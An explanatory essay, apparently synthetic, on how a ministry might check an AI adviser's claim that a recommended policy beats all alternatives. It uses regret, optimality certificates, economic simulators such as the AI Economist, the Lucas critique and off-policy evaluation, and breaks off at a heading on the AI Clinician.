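# Verifying an AI's claim that its policy recommendation beats all alternatives

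## What it means to claim that a policy beats all alternatives

Governments usually choose economic and social policies on the advice of people who know more than ministers do, and AI systems now give some of that advice. Sometimes the advice is that one policy is better than everything else the government could do. Verifying such a claim is a problem for AI oversight, the study of how people can check systems that may know more than they do. It is also an old problem in statistics and economics, because a government sees only the result of the policy it adopts and never what the others would have done.

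Suppose a finance ministry has 100 million euros a year to help unemployed people and currently spends it on training courses. It asks an AI system how best to use the budget. The AI recommends a wage subsidy, paid to any employer who hires someone from the unemployment register, and claims that this policy beats all alternatives. The AI is the adviser. The ministry is the overseer, which must decide whether to believe the adviser even though it knows less. All figures for this ministry are illustrative.

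*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) defines a policy as a sequence of decision rules, each of which takes what the decision-maker can observe at that moment and returns an action. To count as a policy, the ministry's wage subsidy must therefore specify who qualifies, how much the employer receives and for how long, and what happens to a person whom nobody hires within six months. The alternative set is the list or space of policies among which the adviser claims its recommendation is best. The objective is the measure the ministry uses to rank outcomes. For now, let it be the number of people in work a year later who would have been out of work if the ministry had spent nothing.

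### Outcomes that nobody sees

*Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) sets out a notation for what a policy does to a person, building on work by the statistician Donald Rubin. Let u be a jobseeker, t the wage subsidy and c the training course. The potential outcomes are Y_t(u), the person's outcome under the subsidy, and Y_c(u), their outcome under the course. The effect of the subsidy on that person, relative to the course, is the difference Y_t(u) − Y_c(u). Once the ministry has put the person in the subsidy scheme, Y_c(u) becomes a counterfactual outcome, meaning what would have happened under the policy the ministry did not adopt. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, or therefore the effect. Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

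He also insisted that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause. "The subsidy creates jobs" is incomplete until one says what the subsidy is being compared with, and the effect changes with the comparison. A claim that a policy beats all alternatives therefore makes a separate causal comparison for each alternative.

Holland described two ways around the problem. One is to assume that the thing under study stays the same from one moment to the next. A person who flicks a light switch and sees the lamp come on can reasonably conclude that the switch did it, unless the lamp had already been flickering on its own. The other is to estimate an average effect instead of the effect on each individual. Some people get the subsidy, others get the course, and the difference between the two groups is the estimate. Both approaches depend on assumptions that no observation can fully test.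 Averaging also requires many units. The ministry has thousands of jobseekers to compare, but a nationwide subsidy may also change wages, prices and the hiring of people outside the scheme. For those effects the unit is the whole country, so the ministry has only one.

### Objective, alternative set, predicted outcomes

Write V(x) for the value of policy x, meaning the average score on the objective that x would produce, and A for the alternative set. The adviser's claim is then

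V(x) ≥ V(y) for every alternative y in A.

In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, the economist Charles Manski (2026) repeats three questions that any comparison of policies has to answer: what constitutes social welfare, which actions are feasible, and what is known about their consequences. In the formula, these correspond to the objective behind V, the set A, and the predicted outcomes used to score each policy on that objective. An error in any one of these can make the claim fail, even if the other two are correct.

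Suppose the adviser has counted jobs but the ministry cares about poverty. Employers may use the subsidy to hire people who were already closest to finding work, so the policy could rank first on jobs and far lower on poverty. Data can't settle which ranking is right, because in welfare economics, as Manski describes it, values determine what counts as welfare. An adviser that maximises one number also leaves out things most ministries consider. Under the UK government's *Green Book* (2026), the official guidance on comparing spending options, officials must also weigh benefits they cannot express in money, the distribution of gains between groups and places, and the risks.

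The alternative set matters just as much. Bareinboim and colleagues give a stripped-down medical case in which a doctor treats a patient twice, and the second treatment works only if the doctor matches it to the patient's condition at the very start. Among policies that look only at the patient's current condition, the best succeeds half the time. Let the doctor also use the earlier record, and the best policy always succeeds. A certificate that some policy is optimal in the smaller set would be correct, and of little use to the patient. (If one reverses the sign of the objective, the policy that always succeeded becomes the worst available.)

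Real policy decisions have many possible alternatives. The UK government recommends that officials build options from five categories: scope, solution, delivery, implementation and funding. Four choices in each category would give 1,024 combinations, even before varying the amounts of money. Officials draw up a longlist to reduce the risk of overlooking better options, then cut it to a shortlist of about five for detailed analysis. But the longlist may also omit better options. Philosophers of science raise the same problem about arguments that a theory is true because it is the best available explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) describes Bas van Fraassen's objection that the winner may be only "the best of a bad lot", because people may not have thought of the best candidate.

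The main uncertainty in the ministry's predicted outcomes is what share of the subsidised workers would have found work anyway, which the UK government's guidance calls deadweight. At 5,000 euros per hire, the budget pays for 20,000 hires. The subsidy adds 6,000 jobs if deadweight is 70 per cent, but only 2,000 if it is 90 per cent. Suppose the ministry knows that its training courses add 4,000. The subsidy then beats training as long as deadweight stays below 80 per cent, a threshold that the guidance calls a switching value. The ministry cannot work out deadweight by counting subsidised hires, because deadweight depends on what employers would have done without the subsidy.

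### Why refuting the claim is easier than confirming it

One policy y with V(y) greater than V(x) is enough to refute the adviser's claim. Confirming the claim is harder, because the ministry might find that the subsidy beats training, job-search help, public works and cash grants, and there would still be policies it had not examined. The same logic applies to any universal statement. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that one black swan shows that "all swans are white" is false, while no number of white swans can conclusively verify it.

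How much this matters depends on whether the set is closed. If A is a list of five policies, the ministry can in principle check all five. If A is every policy that a given mathematical model allows, a proof may cover infinitely many policies. In its ordinary sense, "all alternatives" includes policies that nobody has yet described, so it fits neither case.

Claims about policies are harder to refute than claims about swans, though. A critic who says that public works would do better is also estimating a counterfactual outcome, and the adviser can dispute the estimate. A bad result does not settle the matter either. If the ministry adopts the subsidy and employment falls, the adviser can answer that there was a recession and that every alternative would have done worse. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) starts from this defence, which any government can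 use after any failure and which observation alone can neither confirm nor refute. Naming one concrete rival still helps, because it narrows the dispute from every possible policy to a single comparison. Debate, an oversight method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge, tries to make use of this kind of narrowing.

### Regret, and claims that ask for less

Regret is how much worse the chosen policy does than the best one in the alternative set:

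R(x) = (the largest V(y) for any y in A) − V(x).

To claim that a policy beats or equals all alternatives is to claim that its regret is zero. Regret is the difference between the outcome of the best policy in the set being compared and the outcome of the chosen one, an idea that *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) traces to the statistician Leonard Savage in 1951. A policy's regret therefore depends on which alternatives are in the set. If a subsidy would add 6,000 jobs and training would add 4,000, the subsidy has no regret. Adding a third policy that would create 9,000 jobs raises the subsidy's regret to 3,000. As Babichenko points out, the outcome of the adopted policy does not reveal its regret, because the outcomes of the alternatives are not observed.

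An overseer that cannot verify zero regret might settle for a weaker claim:

- The policy is better than the status quo, V(x) ≥ V(status quo). This is a single comparison, and the UK government requires a version of it by keeping "business as usual" on every shortlist as a benchmark. It is still a comparison with a counterfactual outcome once the ministry drops the old programme, and a mediocre policy can pass if the old programme was poor.
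- The policy is the best on a stated list. The overseer can read the list and ask why something is absent from it. The claim gives no assurance about anything off the list.
- The policy is within a stated margin of the best, so that R(x) is at most some number ε. This sounds undemanding, but over an open-ended set it requires a ceiling on what any policy could achieve. The ministry has one ceiling for certain, the total number of unemployed people, and it is far too high to help.
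- The policy has the smallest worst-case regret, given what the adviser does not know.

The last of these, minimax regret, suits an adviser that reports uncertainty. *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play* (2025) notes that "optimal" becomes ambiguous when no policy is best in every possible state of the world, so one has to choose a criterion. Minimax regret computes each policy's regret in each state and picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Suppose the adviser can only estimate that deadweight is between 65 and 90 per cent, and that splitting the budget splits the effects in proportion.

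| Use of the budget | Jobs added if deadweight is 65% | Jobs added if deadweight is 90% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on training | 4,000 | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| All on the subsidy | 7,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 60% subsidy, 40% training | 5,800 | 2,800 | 1,200 |

If the ministry must choose one programme, minimax regret favours the subsidy. If it may divide the money, Manski's formula for doing so gives the 60–40 split, so even this cautious claim depends on which alternatives are allowed. Under maximin, which compares only worst outcomes, the ministry would stay with training. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) shows that, in the setting it studies, if the status quo's value is known and the new policy might be worse, maximin keeps the status quo whatever the evidence.

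Minimax regret has weaknesses too. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) shows that several decision rules can satisfy the criterion and still recommend different actions on the same data. The criterion also covers only the states that somebody listed. If the adviser had given the range as 65 to 75 per cent, the subsidy's largest regret would have been zero, and the only dispute would have been whether the adviser had good grounds for that range.

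### An adviser that knows more, and may be honestly wrong

Babichenko uses David Blackwell's strict sense of "more informed", in which one party has all of the other's information and some of its own. Suppose the adviser is more informed than the ministry in this sense. It puts deadweight at 70 per cent after studying millions of employment records, while the ministry's economists, who have only two old schemes to go on, would have said 85. The two figures lead to different recommendations. The ministry cannot redo the calculation, because it lacks the records or the skill to use them. It can also learn little from the disagreement, since a better-informed adviser should sometimes reach conclusions that the ministry would not, and a mistaken adviser will too. If the ministry defers to the adviser, it gives up its check on the recommendation, but if it overrules the adviser, it may throw away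 the information it was seeking.

Assumptions are hard to check for a similar reason. Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility" holds that inferences become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger. Ranking every policy exactly requires very strong assumptions, and an overseer with less expertise than the AI would have difficulty identifying the one the result depends on.

The adviser can be wrong in these ways without lying. It may have maximised jobs in good faith when the ministry wanted to reduce poverty, never have conceived of the better policy, or have extrapolated too far from another country. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) analyses a purely statistical source of honest error. An adviser that picks the option with the highest estimated value tends to pick one it has overestimated. Even if each estimate is unbiased, the winner's will be too high on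 average. In the paper's illustration, quoted in the online entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all truly worth zero and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. With a hundred such options it would average about 2.5, so a wider search reduces the risk of overlooking a good policy but also inflates the winner's estimate.

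If all the estimates are equally noisy, the option with the highest one may still be the best choice, even if that estimate is inflated. The ranking becomes unreliable when some estimates are much noisier than others, as when an adviser compares a familiar programme with a new one. Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting each estimate by Bayesian methods, which generally means moving it towards what one would have expected beforehand, and moving it further where the evidence is weaker. Suppose the ministry would have expected a typical programme to add 3,000 jobs, and the evidence on the subsidy is weak enough to deserve a weight of only one quarter. The adviser's honest estimate of 6,000 then falls to 3,750, below the 4,000 from training.

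## Proofs of optimality inside a model, and simulated economies

An overseer can completely check a claim of optimality when the adviser states a fixed model, meaning formulas for the objective and the limits on policy, and claims only that its recommendation is the best policy within those limits. The adviser can then attach an optimality certificate, a short mathematical proof, which anyone can check, that no alternative inside the model does better.

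### A certificate that takes one sum to check

Suppose the ministry may now divide its 100 million euros between wage subsidies and training. Let x be the number of 25-million-euro blocks it spends on subsidies and y the number it spends on training. If deadweight is 70 per cent, a block adds 1,500 jobs as subsidies and 1,000 as training. Counting in units of 500 jobs, the adviser wants to maximise 3x + 2y. Neither x nor y can be negative, and three limits apply:

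- The budget is four blocks: x + y ≤ 4.
- The ministry has six teams of caseworkers. A block of subsidies needs one team and a block of training needs three: x + 3y ≤ 6.
- Ministers will put at most 75 million euros into subsidies: x ≤ 3.

The adviser recommends x = 3 and y = 1, which scores 11, or 5,500 jobs. There are infinitely many other ways to split the money, so the ministry can't try them all. But it can double the budget limit and add the cap on subsidies:

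2(x + y) + x ≤ 2 × 4 + 3, which simplifies to 3x + 2y ≤ 11.

The left-hand side is now the objective, so no plan within the limits can score more than 11. The ministry has to confirm that the recommended plan is within the limits and scores 11, and check this sum. It does not need to search, or to know how the adviser found the plan.

Problems of this kind, in which the objective and the limits only add up fixed multiples of the variables, are linear programmes. Every linear programme has a dual, a second problem that amounts to looking for the best proof. Give each limit a weight of zero or more: u for the budget, v for the caseworkers and w for the cap. If the weighted limits add up to at least 3x + 2y on the left, then their right-hand sides add up to a ceiling on the objective. Finding the lowest ceiling means solving

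minimise 4u + 6v + 3w, subject to u + v + w ≥ 3 and u + 3v ≥ 2.

The weights u = 2, v = 0 and w = 1 give 11. Weak duality means that every such ceiling is at least as high as the score of every permitted plan. Strong duality means that whenever a linear programme has a best plan, the lowest ceiling equals that plan's score. An honest adviser can therefore always supply a certificate, which needs only one number per limit. *Verifying Integer Programming Results* (2016) calls checking such results "rather straightforward", provided the arithmetic is exact.

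The certificate does not check the 3 in the objective, which came from the deadweight estimate, so its arithmetic would still be correct if that estimate were wrong. If deadweight is 90 per cent, the plan is still the best one but adds 2,500 jobs instead of 5,500. At 95 per cent it adds 1,750, and the ministry would do better to spend two blocks on training, which adds 2,000, and keep the rest.

### Optimality gaps, and problems without short certificates

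Many policy choices come in whole units, because a government either opens a job centre or doesn't. Suppose the ministry must commit money in whole blocks, and ministers lower the cap on subsidies to 62.5 million euros, or 2.5 blocks. Solvers usually handle such problems by branch and bound, which goes as follows:

1. Ignore the whole-block rule. The best plan is then 2.5 blocks of subsidies and about 1.17 of training, which scores 9.83. Dropping a rule can only help, so 9.83 is a ceiling on every whole-block plan.
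2. Find some plan that does obey the rule. Two blocks of subsidies and one of training score 8.
3. Split the problem. Either the ministry buys at most two blocks of subsidies, or it buys at least three. Three would break the cap. With at most two, the ceiling falls to 8.67.
4. Whole blocks always give a whole-number score, so the ceiling rounds down to 8. The plan from step 2 is optimal.

The optimality gap is the distance between the best plan found so far and the ceiling. It is 1.83, or about 920 jobs, after step 2 and zero after step 4. The gap is a proven limit on regret inside the model, so an adviser that stops the search early can still make the weaker claim that its policy is within a stated margin of the best.

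For a large problem, the overseer has to trust the software or check a long record of what it did. *Verifying Integer Programming Results* notes that solvers occasionally return wrong answers. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025) describes a solver that writes a certificate file containing the problem in exact arithmetic and every split and rounding step. A separate program checks the file, and one version of this checker has been formally proved correct. However, the solver simplifies the problem before the search begins, and the certificate format cannot yet cover that stage. The certificate therefore proves optimality only for the simplified problem. For the original problem, it proves only that the final plan is permitted and has the stated score.

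Some problems may have no short certificate. In a convex problem, the permitted region has no dents and the objective has no separate peaks, so a plan that no small change can improve is the best overall. Whole-number rules remove this guarantee, as do many realistic features of an economy, such as a programme that works only above a certain size. A policy with 50 yes-or-no provisions has more than a quadrillion versions, and in the worst case a branch-and-bound proof has to split the problem an enormous number of times. If short certificates always existed, the problem classes NP and co-NP would be the same, which most computer scientists doubt. Some individual problems can still be certified. *Exact Optimality Certification of QPLIB 2096 through Complete Set Partitioning* (2026) gives an exact certificate for one quadratic problem from a benchmark library, by proving a lower bound equal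 to the objective value of a known solution.

### The AI Economist

Most models of an economy are too complicated for a proof of optimality. If the model is a simulation with thousands of interacting decisions, no formula gives the value of a policy, so the adviser has to run the simulation for each policy it wants to evaluate. It can rank the policies it has run, but it has no upper bound on the value of the others.

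The best-known early attempt to find policy this way is *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020), from Salesforce Research. It simulates four workers who move around a grid, gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses for coins. Some workers are more skilled and earn more per house. Each run lasts ten tax years. A simulated planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, and the revenue goes back to the workers in equal shares.

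Workers and planner both learn by reinforcement learning, or trial and error guided by a reward. Each worker's reward rises with its coins and falls with its labour. The planner's reward is productivity (total income) multiplied by equality (one minus the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality). The two have to train together because workers change their behaviour when taxes change, and a tax that suited the old behaviour may not suit the new. This makes learning unstable, so the team first trained the workers without taxes, then gradually raised the highest permitted rate from 10 to 100 per cent.

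The comparison covered four tax policies: no taxes, the 2018 US federal schedule, a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, and the learned planner. The planner scored 16 per cent higher than the Saez formula, the next best. Compared with no taxes, it raised equality by 47 per cent and lowered productivity by 11 per cent.

The Saez formula sets the marginal tax rate at income z to

τ(z) = (1 − G(z)) / (1 − G(z) + α(z)e(z)).

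Here G(z) is the average weight that society gives to people earning more than z, and α(z) describes how many people earn about z compared with how many earn more. The elasticity e(z) is the percentage by which income rises when people keep one per cent more of each extra coin. The best tax rate is lower when people respond more to taxes. The formula assumes that one person's response to a tax does not change anyone else's income, which is false when workers trade.

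The formula's performance depends on the elasticity used. In a second paper, also called *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) found that an ordinary regression on the simulated data gave an elasticity of about 0.87, while the formula performed best with a value of about 3. With illustrative values of 0.4 for G and 2 for α, that change would cut the tax rate from 26 per cent to 9 per cent. The 2020 paper had estimated the elasticity by regression. The 2021 paper used the best-performing value, and the planner's lead over the formula was 12 per cent with four workers and 8.6 per cent with ten. Other things may have changed between the two papers, but a method's lead over a rival always depends partly on how much effort went into improving the rival.

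The later paper also tested the method in a simple economy where everyone makes a single decision and theory gives the optimal taxes. The learned taxes matched this Saez optimum. That is good evidence that the training works, but it doesn't prove that the learned taxes are optimal in the more complicated economy, where the team had shown that the planner beat three alternatives. The team wrote that the training compares billions of designs. This makes it less likely that an obvious improvement was missed, but learning by trial and error can still settle on a design that beats similar ones without being the best overall.

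In 2020 the team also tested one learned schedule on people, who played a version of the game for money in groups of four. The schedule did about as well as the Saez formula on equality times productivity, and better than all three rivals on a measure of welfare that gives more weight to the poor. This is not a clean test of the 16 per cent figure, because the game for people had no trading, the team had rescaled the tax brackets, and in simulation the chosen schedule had been only competitive with the Saez formula. People also did things the simulated workers had not learned, such as trapping each other in corners. Zheng and colleagues wrote in 2021 that their results "are not ready to be implemented as real-world policy".

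### Language models as taxpayers

Later simulations replaced the trained workers with large language models playing people. *EconAgent* (2023) used them as households in a simulated economy and reproduced some familiar macroeconomic patterns, but noted that the agents needed to respond more realistically to small changes in policy. *TaxAgent* (2025) used a language model to set taxes and reported more equality without much loss of productivity.

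In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) used a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, to play 100 workers and a tax planner. Each worker has a written biography and a skill level drawn from a curve fitted to US census data, and chooses to work anywhere from 0 to 100 hours a week. The planner sees the results and may raise or lower each of the seven federal tax rates by up to 20 percentage points a year. In the main experiment, workers also judge whether they are satisfied with their taxes, and a penalty for dissatisfaction can halve a worker's utility.

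The planner's schedule raised social welfare by 93 per cent over the actual US rates. The team then tried variations on a grid around a schedule and kept the best one, which raised welfare by 114 per cent. The planner had therefore not found the best policy, even inside its own simulation. The census data made the distribution of skills realistic, but Karten and colleagues did not compare the workers' responses to taxes with those of real taxpayers. The welfare gain also depends on the size of the dissatisfaction penalty.

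In *Economic World Model*, Mi, Ming and colleagues (2026) trained simulated households to imitate US spending and work records from 2014 to 2018, and fitted the rest of the economy to national statistics. The model's one-year forecasts of output, consumption and capital for 2024 were within 0.8 per cent of the actual figures. A DeepSeek language model then proposed tax policies, ran each one in the simulator and picked the best. Simulated GDP in 2025 was 8.9 per cent higher than when the same language model chose taxes without the simulator, and 10.3 per cent higher in a version with an epidemic.

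These gains are hard to interpret, because the same simulator was used to choose the policies and to score them. The policies were compared only with those of the unaided language model. The extra GDP comes from people working more, with hours up by 13 per cent, or 15 per cent with the epidemic. Changes in hours are among the things the simulator predicts worst. Its error on new data was 0.94, where 0 is perfect prediction and 1 is the error from always guessing the average change. About 24 per cent of the survey records showed no hours worked, compared with 7 per cent of the simulator's predictions.

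The same simulator also supports the opposite advice. When Mi and colleagues asked the language model to raise social welfare instead of GDP, it chose higher and more progressive income taxes. Simulated welfare rose by 34 per cent and GDP fell by 11 per cent compared with the unaided model.

Many studies lack this kind of validation. *GPS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for policy analysis, cites a review by Larooij and Törnberg of 35 studies with language-model agents, 15 of which relied on plausibility alone.

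### The Lucas critique

A model can forecast well and still be useless for comparing policies. The economist Robert Lucas made this argument in 1976 against the large statistical models that governments then used. Those models contain relationships estimated from past behaviour, which depended partly on the policies in force and on what people expected future policy to be. A new policy gives people reason to behave differently, so the old relationships may fail when the government uses them to predict its effects. The standard example is the trade-off between inflation and unemployment. Past data suggested that a government could reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. But once workers and firms came to expect the inflation, they built it into wages and prices, and the gain in employment disappeared.

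The ministry could make the same mistake. Its estimate of deadweight might come from a small, little-noticed scheme that ran for six months. If the ministry announces a permanent national subsidy, employers may postpone hiring until candidates have registered as unemployed. The subsidy would then raise deadweight above the estimate used to justify it.

*DSGE as a Structured World Model* (2026) applies this point to learned models. Dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models are the kind economists built in response to Lucas. The economy's next state is G(s, a), where s is its present state and a is what the government's policy rule does in that state. A model fitted only to data from the old rule learns G and the old rule together. If a new rule does a′ instead, the model's prediction is off by the difference between G(s, a′) and G(s, a). A model that has learned G separately can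 swap in the new rule. But this is not enough when people look ahead, because what they do today depends on the whole future rule, so G changes too.

Zheng and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the AI Economist "does not suffer from the Lucas critique" because its workers learn alongside the tax planner. They had some evidence for this, since the simulated workers learned to pay less tax by alternating between years of high and low income, which nobody had programmed them to do. This tactic would not have appeared in a model with fixed behaviour.

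This answers Lucas's objection to fixed rules, but only for the actions that the simulation contains. The simulated workers can't emigrate, hire an accountant or work off the books. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the ranking of tax systems depends on the choice of welfare measure and on people not responding in ways the model leaves out. Lucas's objection applies more strongly to Mi and colleagues' model, because its households keep the rules they learned from 2014 to 2018 whatever the new tax policy is.

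*Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) argues that language models are less vulnerable to the critique because they can read about a new policy and reason about it. *General Social Agents* (2025) agrees, but bases its agents' instructions on economic or behavioural theory and tests the method by predicting the choices of new human participants in preregistered experiments. The method predicted these choices with substantially less error than an unprompted language model. By contrast, *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) argues that there is no reason to assume that a language model's predictions carry over to settings unlike its training data.

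*HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on whether language models respond to policy as people do. It tested how well 13 models could predict the answers of real US households in six surveys, including how much people spent after receiving tax rebates and stimulus payments. On numerical questions about responses to policies and shocks, the best model, Claude Fable 5.1, had an error 13.6 per cent lower than that from assuming nobody responds. A conventional statistical method trained on the same tasks did better. The language models also tended to exaggerate responses. Three leading models predicted that a household would spend or donate 30 to 40 per cent of a permanent 10 per cent rise in income, while the median household said 5 per cent.

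The error can also go the other way. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, had language models play 100 residents of a simulated town and gave 20 randomly chosen residents 5,000 rupees. The recipients spent 3 to 4 per cent of the money over two simulated weeks. Estimates for human households usually run from 20 to 50 per cent, though generally over longer periods. A government that tested a stimulus payment in this town would conclude that it hardly works, but might conclude that it works very well if it asked the models in *HouseholdBench* instead.

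Simulated people who learn answer part of the critique because they adapt, unlike those in a model with fixed behaviour. A policy recommendation also needs evidence that they adapt as real people would, and that evidence is much weaker.

### How a search finds the simulator's mistakes

The simulated value of policy x is V(x) + e(x), where V(x) is its true value and e(x) is the simulator's error. An optimiser selects the policy with the largest total, so it tends to pick policies whose value the simulator overestimates, as with the optimizer's curse. An error in the simulator's design is worse than random noise because it is the same in every run, so averaging over many runs doesn't reduce it.

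Suppose the ministry's simulator assumes that employers keep subsidised workers once the payments stop. Year-long subsidies, at 5,000 euros per hire, add 6,000 jobs as before. If the adviser shortens the subsidy to three months, at 1,250 euros per hire, the budget pays for 80,000 hires and the simulator reports 24,000 extra jobs. Real employers could dismiss each worker after three months and collect another subsidy for a replacement. The assumption did little harm while the ministry was only considering year-long subsidies. An optimiser that can vary the length will choose the shortest subsidy available, because the assumption is most wrong there.

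A more capable adviser makes this worse if the simulator stays the same, because it searches more thoroughly. The simulated workers in The AI Economist found a tax loophole on their own, and a planner trained in the same way could find loopholes in the simulation. The results of Mi and colleagues fit this pattern, since the GDP gain comes through hours worked, where the model is weak. But lower taxes may really increase work, so the results don't prove that the planner exploited a flaw in the model. Distinguishing between these explanations requires evidence from outside the simulator.

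### Rerunning the recommendation in rival models

One easy check is to run the recommended policy in a model that other people built on different assumptions. This can expose a policy that beats the alternatives only because of a mistake in the original model, since the second model may not contain the same mistake.

Mi and colleagues did something close to this for government borrowing, although not for their recommended taxes. They compared their model with their own version of one that the economist Mark Gertler published in 1999. In both, the government borrowed heavily early on, and debt then came back to the same level as on a reference path. The short-run changes relative to that path were as follows:

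| | Mi and colleagues' model | Gertler's model |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption | +0.68% | +0.24% |
| Total investment | −2.19% | −1.95% |
| Productive capital | no change | −1.48% |
| Output | +0.10% | −0.49% |

In both models, early borrowing raises consumption and lowers investment, but it raises output in one and lowers it in the other. In Mi and colleagues' model, the fall in investment comes entirely out of inventories, so factories and equipment are unaffected, while in Gertler's model they shrink. An adviser maximising output would therefore recommend early borrowing in one model and advise against it in the other. Mi and colleagues say the comparison cannot show which model is right, because nobody has observed the counterfactual outcomes.

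The disagreement is still useful because the overseer can learn from it that the advice depends on what happens to productive capital. That is a much narrower question than which policy is best, and there may be data on it. The overseer could also treat each model as a possible state of the world and compute the policy's regret in each, as in minimax regret.

An even simpler check for simulations that use language models is to replace the language model and change nothing else. When Regmi and colleagues did this, every outcome they measured changed. Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect on any outcome. A policy ranking from such a simulation may therefore reflect the choice of language model more than the economy being simulated.

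Agreement between economic models is weaker evidence than it looks, because economists learn the same theories and fit their models to the same national statistics. If every model leaves out employers who dismiss and rehire workers, the three-month subsidy will look good in all of them. *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting* (2026) describes a test in which a language model learns policy in some simulators and is then tested in others it has not seen. Its hypothesis is that training on several simulators will make the policies more robust but cannot remove the simulators' own errors. A stricter test compares a model's prediction with the result of a randomised trial that was not used to fit the model.

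## What past data can say about policies that were not tried

Simulated employers may behave unlike real ones, so the ministry might prefer to learn from real jobseekers. It has records of who received which kind of help and who found work. Off-policy evaluation uses such records, gathered under one policy, to estimate how a different policy would have performed. The estimate can be good if two conditions hold, but the ministry can test only one of them.

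### Reweighting past cases

Suppose the records cover 1,000 jobseekers, half of them out of work for less than a year and half for longer. Caseworkers gave a wage subsidy to 80 per cent of the short-term group and 20 per cent of the long-term group, and training to everyone else. The adviser now proposes subsidies for everyone in the long-term group and training for everyone in the short-term group. Nobody has tried this policy, but some people in each group happened to receive what it would have given them.

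| Group | Treated as the new policy would treat them | Of these, found work | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term | 100 of 500 | 40 | 5 |
| Short-term | 100 of 500 | 60 | 5 |

Caseworkers treated one person in five as the new policy would, so each of those people gets a weight of five and everyone else gets a weight of zero. The estimated employment rate under the new policy is (5 × 40 + 5 × 60) / 1,000, or 50 per cent.

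In general, the estimate is

V̂ = (1/N) Σ wᵢYᵢ, where wᵢ = π_new(aᵢ | xᵢ) / π_old(aᵢ | xᵢ).

Here N is the number of records, Yᵢ is person i's outcome, xᵢ is the recorded information about them and aᵢ is the help they received. The weight wᵢ is the probability that the new policy would give them that help, divided by the probability that the old policy would. If a policy makes several decisions about each person, the weight is the product of the ratios for those decisions. Statisticians call this method importance sampling.

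*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) explains that the method is right on average, but long sequences of decisions leave very few records to average. If caseworkers made the recommended choice 70 per cent of the time each month, only 1.4 per cent of records would match the new policy for a whole year, and each would count 72 times. A common remedy, weighted importance sampling, divides by the sum of the weights instead of by N. Its estimates vary much less but are somewhat biased.

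Another approach is to train a model to predict each person's outcome under the new policy. The doubly robust estimator combines the two. Write m(x, a) for the model's prediction and a*ᵢ for the new policy's choice for person i. Then

V̂ = (1/N) Σ [ m(xᵢ, a*ᵢ) + wᵢ(Yᵢ − m(xᵢ, aᵢ)) ].

Suppose the ministry's model predicts that 50 per cent of long-term jobseekers would find work with a subsidy, and 55 per cent of short-term jobseekers with training. The average prediction is 52.5 per cent. Among people who actually received that help, 40 and 60 per cent found work. The reweighted errors average −2.5 points, which lowers the estimate to 50 per cent. In large samples, the estimate is right if either the model or the old policy's probabilities are right, because the errors average out to zero in the first case and the correction removes the model's mistakes in the second.

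The name "doubly robust" can mislead, because the model and the reweighting both rely on the same recorded characteristics. *An Instrumental Variable Approach to Confounded Off-Policy Evaluation* (2022) sorts existing estimators into model-based, reweighting and combined types, and notes that none of them can handle factors missing from the records.

### What an overseer can test

Overlap means that, for every kind of person the new policy covers, past decision-makers sometimes did what the policy would do. The ministry can check this by counting. If no long-term jobseeker ever received a subsidy, the formula divides by zero. Gottesman and colleagues write that "we cannot evaluate things that we have not tried". A public works programme that never existed has no overlap at all, so the ministry can't use this method to rank it from past data.

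They also show how little a new policy may overlap with past decisions. They learned a treatment policy from intensive-care records and tested it on 3,855 other patients. On average, only 25 of those patients had received the recommended treatment throughout. Even a policy of always making the doctors' most common choice matched only 167. The 25 also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour periods, compared with 13 for patients in general.

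The other condition, no unmeasured confounding, is that the records include everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. Caseworkers may have given subsidies to people who seemed keen at interview, and keen people find work sooner anyway. If nobody recorded those impressions, the estimated effect of the subsidy will include the effect of being keen. Bareinboim and colleagues distinguish questions about seeing from questions about doing. The records show how subsidised people fared, but the ministry wants to know what would happen if it subsidised people whom caseworkers had passed over.

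No statistical test can prove that the records are complete, but the ministry can ask caseworkers how they decide and look for warning signs. For example, if the subsidy appears to raise people's earnings in the year before they received it, the records are missing something. Records that pass this test can still have other gaps. The economist Robert LaLonde found in 1986 that standard adjustments often failed to reproduce the result of a randomised trial.

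The assumption is more plausible when past decisions followed recorded rules. Drissi, Ettl and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Optimal Action Trees (COAT)*, used a doubly robust estimator to learn prices for premium airline seats from past bookings. Airlines set these prices largely from information they record, such as booking time and fare class. In a 17-week pilot, upsell revenue per booking rose by 6.9 per cent compared with a weighted mix of cases outside the pilot. This supports the claim that the new prices beat the old ones, but not that they beat every other pricing scheme. The assumption is less plausible for decisions by caseworkers and doctors, who see and hear much that they never write down.

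### The AI Clinician

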